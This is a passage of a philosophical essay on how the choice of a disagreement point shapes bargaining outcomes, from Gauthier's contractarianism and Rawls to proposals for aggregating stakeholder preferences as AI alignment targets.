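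So the later theory asks people to look for a Pareto-optimal outcome together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual silence is the obvious candidate. But when Ann and Ben have 100 units to share, every division that uses them all is Pareto-optimal, including 99 for Ann and 1 for Ben. To choose among them, Gauthier adds a principle of fairness, maximin proportionate gain. It compares what each person gains with the most that person could have gained, and makes the smallest of these proportions as large as possible:

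proportionate gain = (outcome − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

This is one minus the relative concession of 1986, so it selects the same outcome if the minimum and maximum are the same. Gauthier had changed his mind about division in the meantime, and even endorsed Nash's solution in 1993, but he still needed a minimum throughout.

Whether an equal division of the 100 units satisfies the principle depends on the baseline. If the minimum is (30, 30), the division satisfies it, because Ann and Ben could each gain at most 40 and each gains 20, half of the potential gain. If the minimum is (40, 10), each could gain at most 50, and the division violates the principle because Ann gains 10, a fifth of her potential gain, while Ben gains 40, four-fifths of his.

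Hurley reports that Gauthier still forbids people to make themselves better off by making others worse off in his late essays, although his new account of rationality might seem to supply a minimum that allows it. That account tells people to find strategies that leave everyone better off than if each had made the best reply to the others. For Ann and Ben, the outcome of best replies is the raid, so they would count from (40, 10) and Ann would get 65. Gauthier does not accept this, and the ban is now part of what he means by mutual advantage. He adopts Rawls's description of society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage, and regards it as the only acceptable conception of society for working out what people would voluntarily agree to. The central idea of the proviso therefore still excludes Ann's raid, but now as part of an ideal of voluntary cooperation.

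Gauthier needs this ban for his social criticism too. Hurley quotes his complaint that in most societies an elite group of men takes the largest share of the benefits, and that the result is neither efficient nor fair. Gauthier can show that the result is inefficient without choosing a baseline, but he needs one to show that it is unfair by his principle. Suppose that the elite has 70 units, everyone else has 20, and a better arrangement would produce 100. If people count their gains from the present, as Binmore would have them do, the elite should get 75 and everyone else 25. To condemn the elite's share, Gauthier has to disregard at least some of what the elite already has.

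Ann's reason to accept the ban can be found in Gauthier's late essays, which compare morality with friendship. Someone who keeps up a friendship only for what she gets out of it is not a true friend, and she misses the benefits that true friends enjoy. Similarly, Gauthier argues, only people who treat a promise as a reason in itself can enjoy the benefits of a moral life. On this view, a person's own benefit is one of several sources of reasons.

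This is a more believable account of why decent people keep their word than the 1986 theory offered. But it gives up the rule Gauthier set himself in 1979, to use no premise stronger than the pursuit of one's own preferences. It also doesn't establish which practice people should be loyal to. Ann and Ben could sincerely keep their promises to each other under a practice that divides the 100 units into 65 and 35. The benefits of being trustworthy give Ann a reason to be a true cooperator, but they don't require her to cooperate on the proviso's terms.

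### Symmetry between the parties

Some contractarians argue that the idea that the parties are equally rational supports symmetry, the condition that the parties should get equal payoffs if the bargaining problem would be the same after they changed places. If Ann and Ben start from (30, 30) and have 100 units to share, symmetry gives them 50 each.

A good deal depends on this condition. Binmore cites a theorem by the economist Alvin Roth about what happens without it. Nash's other conditions then permit a weighted version of his solution, which maximises

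(u₁ − d₁)^β × (u₂ − d₂)^γ

for any positive weights β and γ. If β is twice γ, Ann gets two-thirds of the 40 units of surplus and ends up with about 57. Other weights would give her anything between 30 and 70. Symmetry makes the weights equal, so it accounts for the impartiality of the result.

John Thrasher argued in 2014 that relying on symmetry fatally undermines both Gauthier's theory and those built on Nash's solution, because rationality alone does not require symmetry. These theories are meant to show that rational people would arrive at one particular rule of justice, but they yield a single answer only with symmetry as an added constraint.

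Nash's demand game shows why rationality alone might not be enough. If Ben is certain that Ann will demand 60 of the 100 units, his best demand is 40, and if Ann is certain that he will demand 40, her best demand is 60. Neither makes a mistake, and the same is true of every other pair of demands that adds up to 100. Equally rational people also need not make the same choice. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If both knew that equal rationality would lead them to the same choice, the second player would have a reason to choose differently.

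Johanna Thoma replied in 2015 that symmetry can be derived without moral assumptions once the contractarian question is clear. Contractarians ask what rational people would agree on if they deliberated about how to organise society, not what a negotiation with fixed rules would produce, and Gauthier leaves the procedure largely to the bargainers. This supports Thoma's argument because many unequal results come from details of the procedure. In Rubinstein's model with δ at 0.9, for example, the proposer gets 5 units more than the other side just for making the first offer. Without such details, nothing in the description of the problem would explain why Ann should get more than Ben.

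That makes symmetry plausible as a condition on ideal deliberation, though it may not satisfy someone who thinks rational people could also settle on an unequal division by accident or custom. Thoma describes what the parties' beliefs must be like when they reach agreement, but she doesn't claim to show how their beliefs come to match, or that they could converge on only one division.

Even a complete defence of symmetry would not settle which baseline to use. The bargain from (40, 10) can be made symmetrical, because the zero of each utility scale is arbitrary. If we subtract 40 from Ann's utilities and 10 from Ben's, both start at zero with 50 units of gains to share, and the problem is the same for each of them. Symmetry then requires a gain of 25 each, which gives Ann 65 units and Ben 35 on the original scales. If Thoma is right, her argument supports this result as much as it supports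 an equal division from (30, 30).

One could extend symmetry to the baseline and require the parties to start out equal. But Ann and Ben are not equally strong, so a theorist who treats them as if they were has to explain why strength shouldn't count. The requirement would also go further than Gauthier wants, because it would remove the advantages of talent that his proviso leaves in place.

Another response is to make the theory less ambitious. In *Minimal Morality*, Michael Moehler confines contractarian morality to cases of deep and lasting moral disagreement, where he defends a restricted version of Kant's categorical imperative as the uniquely rational way to resolve conflicts. Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone*, doubt that even this narrower project succeeds. It reduces what the bargain has to justify, but people who disagree deeply about morality may also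 be unequal in power, so they still need a starting point for the bargain.

### Rawls's openly moral starting point

Rawls puts a moral judgement into his starting point openly and on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes the people in his original position as idealisations that isolate the features of real people relevant to justification. Rawls leaves out Ann's strength because he thinks it should have no bearing on what is just.

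Rawls's theory also has a baseline. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, points out that Rawls's difference principle implicitly uses equal division as a benchmark. The principle permits inequalities only if they make the worst-off as well off as possible. Suppose that Ann and Ben can organise their work in three ways, with results of (50, 50), (70, 60) and (90, 55). The principle selects (70, 60), because it gives the worse-off person the most. Both are better off than under equal division, so each can regard the inequality as a benefit.

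Rawls contrasts this with mutual advantage in the weaker sense that everyone gains compared with their present or expected situation. Otsuka notes that in a society where property is already very unequal, partly through luck, differences in bargaining power that come from past injustice would taint such gains. The deal that gives Ann 65 units and Ben 35 is mutually advantageous in the weaker sense, since both do better than under the raid, but it fails Rawls's test because Ben gets less than he would from an equal share.

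The objection to Gauthier's proviso therefore has no force against Rawls. Critics can argue that equality is the wrong benchmark, but they can't accuse him of hiding a moral premise that he states openly. But he gives up trying to persuade people who care only about their own ends. Binmore complains that Rawls sees no need to refer to a state of nature, so nothing in his theory ensures that each person does at least as well as she would without an agreement. If Ann and Ben could produce only 60 units together, an equal division would give Ann 30, although she could get 40 by raiding. Rawls relies on people's sense of justice to make them keep to fair terms in such cases, whereas Gauthier hoped to give Ann a reason to accept the terms even if she lacked one.

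## Disagreement points in proposals to aggregate preferences for AI

People who want to settle an AI system's aims by a bargain propose that the system follow terms its stakeholders would accept, where the stakeholders are everyone with an interest in how it behaves. There could be millions of stakeholders, and they may never meet, so the designers would have to work out the agreement for them. To do that, the designers need to decide what would happen if there were no agreement. Ann and Ben can find out what would happen if their talks failed, since Ann would either raid Ben or leave him alone, but the designers may have no comparable fact to find.

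### Why bargain instead of voting or adding

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one ranking or objective for an AI system to follow. The familiar methods are voting and adding up utilities. Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, examines a version of each as an alignment target, meaning what an AI system should be aligned with. Under the first, the system follows the verdicts of a real or simulated "moral parliament", whose members represent the stakeholders' moral views. Under the second, it maximises socially expected choiceworthiness. Roughly, every option gets a score under each moral view, based on the strength of the reasons for it, and the system picks the option with the highest average score, giving more weight to views with more support.

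Both targets are meant to stop AI systems from serving the values of only one part of society. Lloyd argues that both targets have several serious problems, in particular that they pass over attractive compromises. He defends a target based on bargaining theory instead.

A case adapted from *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) shows how a compromise can lose. In a quarry, 10 giraffes are stuck in Shaft A and 20 canaries in Shaft B, and both shafts are flooding. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 10 canaries. Partly blocking both kills every animal. On Peter Singer's view, a canary's life counts for as much as a giraffe's, while on Shelly Kagan's view it counts for less, say a quarter as much.

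| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Shaft A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Block Shaft B | 20 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8.5 | 24.5 | 136 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the two views have equal support, adding the scores favours Shaft B, which is Singer's first choice and the worst of the three sensible options for Kagan. A simple-majority parliament would also choose Shaft B if slightly more than half of its members held Singer's view. Nash's rule, counting gains from zero, selects the option that scores fairly high on both views.

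Adding scores also requires a common scale. Singer and Kagan can both count in giraffe lives, but many moral views have no shared unit. If we multiplied all of Kagan's scores by ten, the largest sum would move from Shaft B to Shaft A, but Nash's choice would stay the same. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider one advantage of their bargaining approach to be that it doesn't require putting theories on a common scale.

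Not everyone who has worked through these arguments is persuaded. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) model a person who is unsure which moral theory is true by treating the theories as parties to a bargain. They tentatively conclude that this approach is worse overall than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

### When the bargaining is a metaphor

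Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model weights each theory by the person's confidence in it. It then selects the option with the largest weighted Nash product, where each theory's gains are measured from a disagreement point.

But moral theories can't actually negotiate or leave a negotiation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the bargaining as only metaphorical, and write that there is "not obviously any empirical fact of the matter" about what would happen without agreement. They therefore treat the disagreement point as something the theorist chooses in order to reach a satisfactory theory of what to do under moral uncertainty. Choosing it this way requires some independent idea of which results are satisfactory.

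The point carries over to AI only in part, because stakeholders are real people who may have real alternatives. If three companies are deciding whether to build a system together, there is a fact, however hard to discover, about what each would do if they failed to agree. But if one company has already decided to build the system and simulates a bargain among its users, no user's refusal would stop the project. The company can work out what users would get if it abandoned the system, left it unchanged, or let one of them control it, but it still won't know which of these outcomes should serve as the disagreement point.

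*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) faces a similar difficulty. It concerns agents who never interact but whose decisions are correlated, so each can treat its own choice as evidence about what the others will choose. Each might therefore act on a compromise that would benefit them all, without any bargaining. One natural baseline is the equilibrium in which each agent does what is best for itself, given its beliefs about the others. Another is Nash's threat point, but a compromise based on it may leave an agent worse off than an equilibrium without compromise would. Coercion seems irrelevant because nobody makes explicit threats, but nobody makes explicit offers either, and the paper allows that threats might matter for the same reason that bargaining does. It leaves the choice of a disagreement point as an important question for future work.

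### What disagreement could mean

Suppose a new AI system could produce 100 units a year for Ann and Ben, and its designers want to divide them in a way that both would agree to. An older system now gives Ann 40 units and Ben 20, but it is about to shut down, after which each could produce 10 by hand. Ann also has enough computing power to build her own system, which would give her 60 units, while Ben has no computing power. Each would most like all 100 units. The table shows how Nash's rule divides the units from six baselines.

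| Baseline | Ann's baseline | Ben's baseline | Ann's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Doing nothing | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Each party's worst available outcome | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Random dictator, equal chances | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Best alternative without a deal | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| Everyone dies | −1,000 | −3,000 | 100 | 0 |

The status quo is usually the easiest baseline to observe. Using it means assuming that present arrangements would continue without an agreement, and it favours whoever benefits most from them. Here that assumption is false because the older system is closing. A designer who uses the status quo anyway gives Ann 10 extra units because of a system that neither party will have.

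Using doing nothing as the baseline avoids this mistake, since it counts what would actually follow if nobody acted, but it favours people who can manage well without the system. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the utilities of the available options don't determine this baseline, so someone has to specify which outcome counts as doing nothing. That can be hard with an AI system already in use. Doing nothing might mean that the system declines a request, that it carries on as before, or that its owners switch it off, and these can leave people in very different positions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also suggest a related baseline, the option that is best on non-moral grounds.

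#### Worst outcomes and lotteries

Setting the baseline at each party's worst available outcome requires no forecast, because one can find these outcomes by going through the list of options. The resulting baseline may be a situation that could not occur. Ann's worst outcome is Ben getting everything, and Ben's is Ann getting everything, so the baseline of (0, 0) combines two outcomes that cannot both happen. This choice of baseline favours people whose worst outcome is fairly mild.

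This baseline's weakness is that it depends on options nobody wants. In the quarry, it is (0, 0) only because partly blocking both shafts is an option. Without that option, it would be (10, 5). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest a variant that considers only the Pareto frontier, which would exclude an option this bad for both views. In the quarry, the choice of baseline does not change the result. Blocking neither shaft gives the largest product of gains from both (0, 0) and (10, 5), and if blocking neither is itself the baseline, no other option improves on it for both views.

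A random dictator is a lottery in which each party has some chance of imposing its favourite option. For moral theories, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set each theory's chance equal to the person's confidence in it. For people, one could give everyone the same chance, so that a group's influence would be proportional to its size. They also prove that, with two views and only two options on which those views disagree, Nash's rule leads back to this lottery if it starts from the worst outcomes. Let λ be the probability of the first option, and suppose that the view favouring it has 75% of the weight. The two gains are then proportional to λ and 1 − λ, and

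λ^0.75 × (1 − λ)^0.25

is largest when λ is 0.75.

Equal chances don't always mean equal bargaining positions. Suppose Ann's utility is the number of units she receives, while Ben dislikes risk and his utility is the square root of the units he receives. A coin toss for all 100 units is worth as much to Ann as 50 units for certain, but only as much as 25 to Ben. With the coin toss as the baseline, Nash's rule gives Ann about 63 units and Ben about 37. If each had started with control of half the system instead, they would have kept 50 units each, since neither could gain without the other losing.

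People can also gain from having destructive tastes. Suppose that in the original example, where neither minds risk, Ann's favourite plan gives her all 100 units and ruins Ben's well, leaving him with −40. A coin toss between their favourites is still worth 50 to Ann but only 30 to Ben. Bargaining from (50, 30) gives her 60 and him 40, although the final agreement leaves his well alone. Ann gains without anyone making a threat, merely because her favourite plan is now worse for Ben.

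#### Going it alone

In an actual negotiation, the obvious baseline is the best that each party could do without a deal. Andrew Critch used it in 2017 in early work on AI systems that serve more than one party. Its advantage over the simulated baselines is that it reflects who could leave. If Ann can get 60 units from her own system, she has no reason to join a shared project that offers her 50. But as in Binmore's example of the workers, this establishes only that she must get at least 60. If her gains are also measured from 60, she gets 75. Either way, the baseline favours whoever already has computing power, data and money.

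*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers what happens if stakeholders cannot agree on a shared system. If a system has little effect on outsiders, the paper argues, little is lost when each party runs its own, since they give up only the gains from cooperation. Disagreement is more dangerous when a system seriously harms other people. Suppose that Ann's private system would use up the water on which Ben's 10 units depend. Without an agreement, Ben would then have nothing, so the baseline would be (60, 0) and Ann would get 80 of the 100 units instead of 75.

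The paper suggests that an agreement shaped by such alternatives may be acceptable if all stakeholders benefit compared with "an originally fair bargaining position", subject to further conditions of symmetry. It cites Gauthier and Binmore for this idea. Ben could object that a position in which Ann owns all the computing power is not originally fair.

Parties can also act independently by dividing a common resource and each using its share. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor, Jane, who is equally torn between two moral theories. One implies that adding happy people to the world is good, and the other implies that adding anyone is bad. If she allocates half of her money according to each theory, the first half pays for fertility treatment and the second for contraception. The two projects cancel out, so by both theories' standards the result is the same as doing nothing, and almost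 any plan that is good by both standards would improve on it. Both theories rank spending everything on bed nets against malaria higher, and Kaczmarek and colleagues think that she should do this. If the theories had instead recommended two charities that didn't interfere with each other, dividing the money would have been much better by both standards, and a compromise would have had to improve on that outcome.

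#### Starting from death

One could also set the baseline at the death of everyone, far below anything the parties expect. Almost any arrangement is better than that for almost everybody, so hardly anyone could reject a proposal for leaving them worse off than the baseline. This baseline also seems to treat people alike, since everyone suffers the same fate.

But they don't all lose the same amount by it. Suppose Ann would give up 10 units of output to avoid a 1% risk of death and Ben would give up 30. If a unit of output is worth 1, death is worth about −1,000 to her and −3,000 to him. Nash's rule gives Ann all 100 units, because Ben has so much more to lose from disagreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives her about 74.

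The algebra shows what has happened. Let D₁ and D₂ be the distances from zero down to the two baselines, and let u₁ and u₂ be what the parties get from an option. Nash's product is

(D₁ + u₁)(D₂ + u₂) = D₁D₂ + D₂u₁ + D₁u₂ + u₁u₂

The first term is the same for every option, and the last hardly matters if the distances are much larger than anything at stake. The rule then comes close to maximising u₁/D₁ + u₂/D₂, a weighted sum of utilities in which a person's other interests count for less the more she fears death. A very low baseline therefore removes much of the protection against lopsided outcomes that made Nash's rule attractive.

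A designer could use death as the baseline only for a preliminary bargain, whose result would become the baseline for the real one. The preliminary bargain could also leave out preferences about how other people live, by treating each person as if everyone else's experiences were already as she would like them to be. Ann could then no longer gain by wanting Ben to do badly, but she could still gain by fearing death less than he does, unless the real bargain somehow undid that effect.

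### An option that nobody proposes

An example from the Effective Altruism Forum shows that the worst-case baseline can have the same effect. Two parties must choose between options A and B. Compared with the status quo, the first party gains 2 from A and 4 from B, while the second gains 10 from A and 6 from B. The product of the gains is 20 for A and 24 for B, so B wins.

If we measure gains from the worst case, which is 10,000 below the status quo for the first party and 2 below it for the second, option A gives gains of 10,002 and 12, and option B gives 10,004 and 8. The products are 120,024 and 80,032, so A wins.

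Both parties value A and B as before, but the result changes with the baseline because Nash's rule responds to proportional gains. Moving from A to B doubles the first party's gain when gains are measured from the status quo. Measured from the worst case, the same move raises that party's gain by only one part in 5,000, while the second party's gain falls by a third. The rule then selects A, although the first party prefers B, because that party has more to lose from the worst case, which nobody is proposing.

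The example doesn't depend on a number as large as 10,000. Suppose that the first party's worst case is L below the status quo and the second's is still 2 below. Option A wins when

(L + 2) × 12 > (L + 4) × 8

which is true whenever L is greater than 2. A worst case of 3 below the status quo would be enough.

This matters for AI systems because someone has to draw up the list of options. A stakeholder who wants A could propose a plan that would be terrible for the first party and nearly harmless to everyone else. Nobody would vote for the plan, but under the worst-case baseline, listing it could decide the outcome. Limiting the list to options on the Pareto frontier would not reliably prevent this, since the plan stays on the frontier if it is slightly better for somebody than every alternative.

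### What people regard as a good compromise

If no fact settles how to aggregate preferences, one can at least ask which results people find reasonable. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the Nash product with the utilitarian sum. Participants read that a local health department wanted advice on three proposals, which would affect three equally large groups, and chose the proposal that was the best compromise. The benefits were shorter waits for an appointment, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. In one scenario, the proposals would reduce the average cost of a visit by these amounts:

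| Proposal | Group "apple" | Group "bee" | Group "cow" | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the second proposal and the product favours the third.

The main set of scenarios used only the values 1, 51 and 101. The two rules disagreed in 162 of the 19,657 such scenarios, and the researchers drew 18 of those 162 at random. They presented each with all four kinds of benefit and obtained three answers to every version, for a total of 216 answers in each condition. The conditions differed in the charts participants saw. The proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area in a bar chart, and the proposal with the largest product filled the largest volume in a three-dimensional chart. Some participants saw both charts and some saw neither.

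| Charts shown | Chose the Nash product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the remaining proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 | 26 | 25 |
| Volume | 145 | 38 | 33 |
| Both | 158 | 24 | 34 |
| None | 116 | 37 | 63 |

Between 54% and 76% of answers favoured the Nash product, and never more than 18% favoured the sum. The 76% figure came from people who had seen only the area chart, even though that chart should have nudged them towards the sum. Moore and colleagues saw the same trend in scenarios with values drawn from the whole range between 1 and 101. People also preferred the Nash product to a rule that maximises what the worst-off group gets, and to sums with a penalty for inequality, wherever these rules disagreed with it.

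The result without charts is weaker than it looks, because many people probably found the numbers hard to understand. Even when both rules recommended the same proposal, people without charts chose it in only 56 of 132 cases. The participants were also an unusual group of online workers in the United States, and only 646 of the 3,239 people who took a test on reading charts passed it. Still, the preference for the product over the sum is large and appears in every condition.

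The same researchers gave the task to language models, including a 2023 version of GPT-4. When the Nash product and the sum favored different proposals, GPT-4 chose the Nash product's in 60 to 67 of 72 cases, depending on which descriptions of the two calculations it received, and never chose the sum's. But when the two rules agreed, it did clearly better than chance only if it had received a description of the Nash calculation.

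It is less clear how much the choice of rule matters in practice. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing collections of moral judgements, and by their counts the two gave different answers in 0.7% to 1.5% of cases. They also cite earlier work by Bakker and colleagues, who trained a language model to write statements that people with different views could accept. Taking individual preferences into account helped, but it made little difference whether the system combined them using the Nash product, the sum or the position of the worst-off person.

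#### Is the baseline a significant assumption?

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the Nash product needs a disagreement point, but they don't consider specifying one a significant assumption. They argue that someone who can assign utilities to all the proposals can usually assign one to disagreement too, since it is like one more action, doing nothing. In their own studies they stipulate the disagreement point, giving it as one in one place and zero in another, and they use zero when they calculate the products.

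Even moving the baseline from zero to one changes how the proposals score. With a baseline of one, the second proposal gives the "apple" group no gain, so the proposal's product is zero however much the other groups receive. In effect, each group can veto any proposal that leaves it at the baseline. With a baseline of zero, a benefit of $1 is enough to remove the veto. In the scenario above, the third proposal wins with either baseline.

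A larger change does. Suppose that, if the groups failed to agree, the "apple" group's visits would become $17 dearer, while costs for the other groups would stay as they are. The second proposal now gives "apple" a gain of 18 and the third gives it a gain of 68. The products are

18 × 101 × 101 = 183,618

68 × 51 × 51 = 176,868

Nash's rule therefore switches to the second proposal, which saves the "apple" group $1 a visit instead of $51. The group loses $50 a visit because its position without an agreement has worsened. The participants who liked the equal proposal probably wouldn't see this as a reason to abandon it, but the experiments didn't test this because their scenarios held the baseline fixed.

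Moore and colleagues are right that assigning a utility to disagreement is no harder than assigning one to a proposal, once we know which outcome disagreement would bring. The difficulty is identifying that outcome. They list several possible disagreement points: a utility of zero, some extreme value, or the result of another default strategy. In the health scenarios, people can take present conditions as the default. There is no such obvious default for an AI system that has to weigh the interests of millions of people, some of whom could build rival systems.

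### Bargaining and expected utility

A designer who has chosen a baseline has another problem if the AI system is supposed to rank its options as an expected-utility maximiser would. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) show that no ranking that satisfies the standard expected-utility axioms can always agree with the Nash solution, or with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They call the result well known and give a short proof. They write about economics in general, but the proof applies to any arbitrator.

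Suppose that one option is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and that another is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Ben. Ann and Ben both start from 0. The two bargaining solutions recommend a fair coin toss between the options, which is worth 0.5 to each person. They don't recommend either option by itself, so an arbitrator who follows them must strictly prefer the toss to each option. But by the axioms, someone who prefers the toss to the first option must prefer the second option to the first, and someone who prefers the toss to the second option must prefer the first to the second. The arbitrator would therefore have to prefer each option to the other, which is impossible.

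One could reply that the axioms are wrong. Tossing a coin between two people with equal claims seems fairer than favouring one of them, but the axioms rule out preferring the coin toss when both outcomes are equally good. Peitler and Schlag prefer to keep the axioms. They propose adding up the proportionate gains that Gauthier compares in his later principle, with the disagreement point as the minimum, and choosing the option with the largest total.

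When Ann and Ben divide 100 units, however, every division between their two baselines gives the same sum, so this rule is indifferent between an equal split and one that gives Ann the entire surplus. The rule also still needs the baseline to measure each gain and to rule out options that would leave somebody worse off than disagreement.

Alternatively, the designers could use the bargain only once, to set weights, and then have the system maximise a weighted sum. If each party's weight is one divided by its gain at Nash's solution, that solution is among the outcomes with the largest weighted sum. The system would then satisfy the axioms. But the weights depend on gains over the baseline, so a doubtful baseline would keep influencing decisions, even about options nobody had thought of when the weights were set.

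### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent technical work has focused on finding or applying a bargaining solution. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) deals with AI agents that propose how to divide a benefit among several stakeholders, each of whom may accept or reject the proposal. An agent that learns from human negotiations picks up human habits, such as sticking too closely to first offers and often settling early when a better deal was possible. The paper therefore uses Nash's solution as the standard, measuring each party's gains from its disagreement point.

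That may well correct the mistakes of human negotiators. But even if a system finds Nash's solution perfectly, its answer can be no better than the disagreement points it is given. Given (40, 10) for Ann and Ben, it would treat 65 and 35 as the right answer and an equal split as an error.

Other proposals use the idea of agreement more loosely. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, a February 2026 paper by Levine and colleagues listed by MINT Research, proposes basing alignment on agreements that diverse stakeholders would endorse. What people would endorse depends on what they expect to happen without an agreement, so such a proposal must also describe that alternative to predict what they would endorse.

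Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025), in *Negotiative Alignment*, start from a study of public space in Montreal with 35 residents, including wheelchair users, older people and LGBTQIA2+ people. Twelve of the residents rated 20 streets from 1 to 4. Wheelchair users gave Rue Commune a 1 for accessibility, while some LGBTQIA2+ participants gave it a 4. Group discussion resolved some disagreements, such as whether a street had ramps, but others remained. Averaging the ratings would hide these, so Mushkani and colleagues want AI tools for urban design to keep track of each group's preferences and reconcile them through formal bargaining, for which they cite Nash as well as Kalai and Smorodinsky.

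If people can't agree on a new design for a street, the natural assumption is that the city leaves it as it is. Wheelchair users would then bargain from a street they can barely use, while the others would bargain from one that already suits them. As with Ann and Ben, the group that starts worse off would tend to end worse off, so the new design could repeat the old one's exclusions.

Mushkani and colleagues would also adjust each group's weight as the negotiation proceeds, which could offset a poor starting point. With a baseline of (40, 10), Ben would get an equal share of the 100 units if his weight in Nash's product were four times Ann's, since he would receive 40 of the 50 units of surplus. A designer could reach the same division with equal weights by moving the baseline to (30, 30).

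## Whether the objection to Gauthier applies to AI

A designer who moves the baseline from (40, 10) to (30, 30) has decided that Ann's power to raid Ben shouldn't increase her share. Gauthier made the same decision, and his critics replied that rationality alone couldn't justify it. One could object to AI systems that rely on bargaining in a similar way:

1. What a bargaining procedure recommends depends on the disagreement point.
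2. The stakeholders' preferences don't determine that point.
3. To choose it, someone has to judge what people may keep, or use as leverage, if there is no deal.
4. The procedure is therefore not morally neutral.

This argument is a reconstruction. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which relates game theory to training AI agents by reward, describes the disagreement point as a fallback that a designer "must specify and usually leaves implicit". Greaves and Cotton-Barratt made a similar point about bargains between moral theories. But none of the AI papers discussed here combines these steps or compares the result with the objection to Gauthier, and the examples with Ann and Ben do not come from those papers.

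### How much depends on the baseline

The baseline accounts for all the inequality when Ann and Ben divide 100 units, but it matters less when they care about different things. Suppose an AI system has to settle how much water its data centre may use and how it handles personal records. Getting her way on water is worth 80 to Ann, and getting her way on records is worth 20. For Ben the values are reversed. If Ann gets her way on water and Ben gets his way on records, both get 80.

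Nash's rule selects this trade whether the baseline is (0, 0) or (60, 0). But if Ann and Ben were dividing 100 units from a baseline of (60, 0), she would get 80 and he would get 20. The objection is therefore most serious where one person's gain is another's loss, as is often the case with money, computing power or control over the system.

### Methods that need no disagreement point

A designer could avoid the need for a disagreement point by adding up people's utilities. Moving the zero of one person's scale changes the total for every option by the same amount, so the options stay in the same order. Voting doesn't need a disagreement point either, because it uses only people's rankings.

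Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, already resembles a vote. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices to score answers, and the language model learns to produce high-scoring answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under idealised conditions these scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The calculation takes no account of what would happen if people failed to agree.

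But these methods also require value judgements. As the quarry case showed, the choice of common unit can change which option has the largest total. Peitler and Schlag give the example of a monopolist who can charge students and adults different prices or the same price. Consumer surplus, the usual measure of how well buyers do, is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they actually pay. One can add the two groups' surpluses in dollars, or first divide each group's surplus by its maximum, the surplus it would get if the seller charged only the cost of production.

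| | Separate prices | Single price |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Sum in dollars | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| Students' share of their maximum | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adults' share of their maximum | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Sum of shares | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The sum in dollars is higher with a single price. The sum of shares is higher with separate prices if there are as many students as adults, but not if students make up less than about 29% of the buyers. The buyers' preferences are the same in all these cases.

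Peitler and Schlag scale each person's utility so that the worst option is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. They offer two versions of this rule, one covering only the available options and the other covering every option possible in the setting. They describe each version as a normative judgement about what may matter, and warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

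If only the available options count, the list of options can have the same effect as a worst-case baseline. Suppose plan A gives Ann 60 and Ben 30, while plan B gives Ann 40 and Ben 45. With only these two plans, the scaled totals are equal. Adding a third plan that gives Ann 0 and Ben 30 makes plan B win, because the difference between 60 and 40 is now only a third of Ann's range. If the third plan instead gives Ann 40 and Ben 0, plan A wins. Neither addition is better for anyone than the plans already listed.

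The list of options can change the result of a vote too. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. If someone adds a slightly worse rewording of B, those 60 people rank A first, B second and the rewording third, while the other 40 rank B first, the rewording second and A third. With two points for a first place and one for a second, A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins. Halpern and colleagues point out that this problem arises naturally with language models, which often generate many versions of the same answer. One remedy gives less weight to answers that have many near-copies, but the designer must then specify when two answers count as near-copies.

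Comparisons also leave out how much people care. A population that is indifferent between two answers produces the same data as one split evenly between strong supporters of each. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one is enough to tell such populations apart. The designer would still have to decide how much strong preferences should count.

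The textbook chapter *Aggregation* notes more generally that different voting rules can select different winners from the same preferences, so choosing a rule is itself a value judgement. The same applies to the choice between Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calls a choice of axiom.

*Aggregation* also discusses the economist Amartya Sen's paradox about preferences over other people's lives. In Sen's example, a prude and a lewd person disagree about who should read a scandalous book. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd person read it. The lewd person most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides about his own reading, the lewd person reads the book and the prude doesn't, yet both would prefer that the prude read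 it instead. A designer who wants to protect private choices has to decide which choices are private regardless of what other people want, and this is close to deciding what people may keep if there is no deal.

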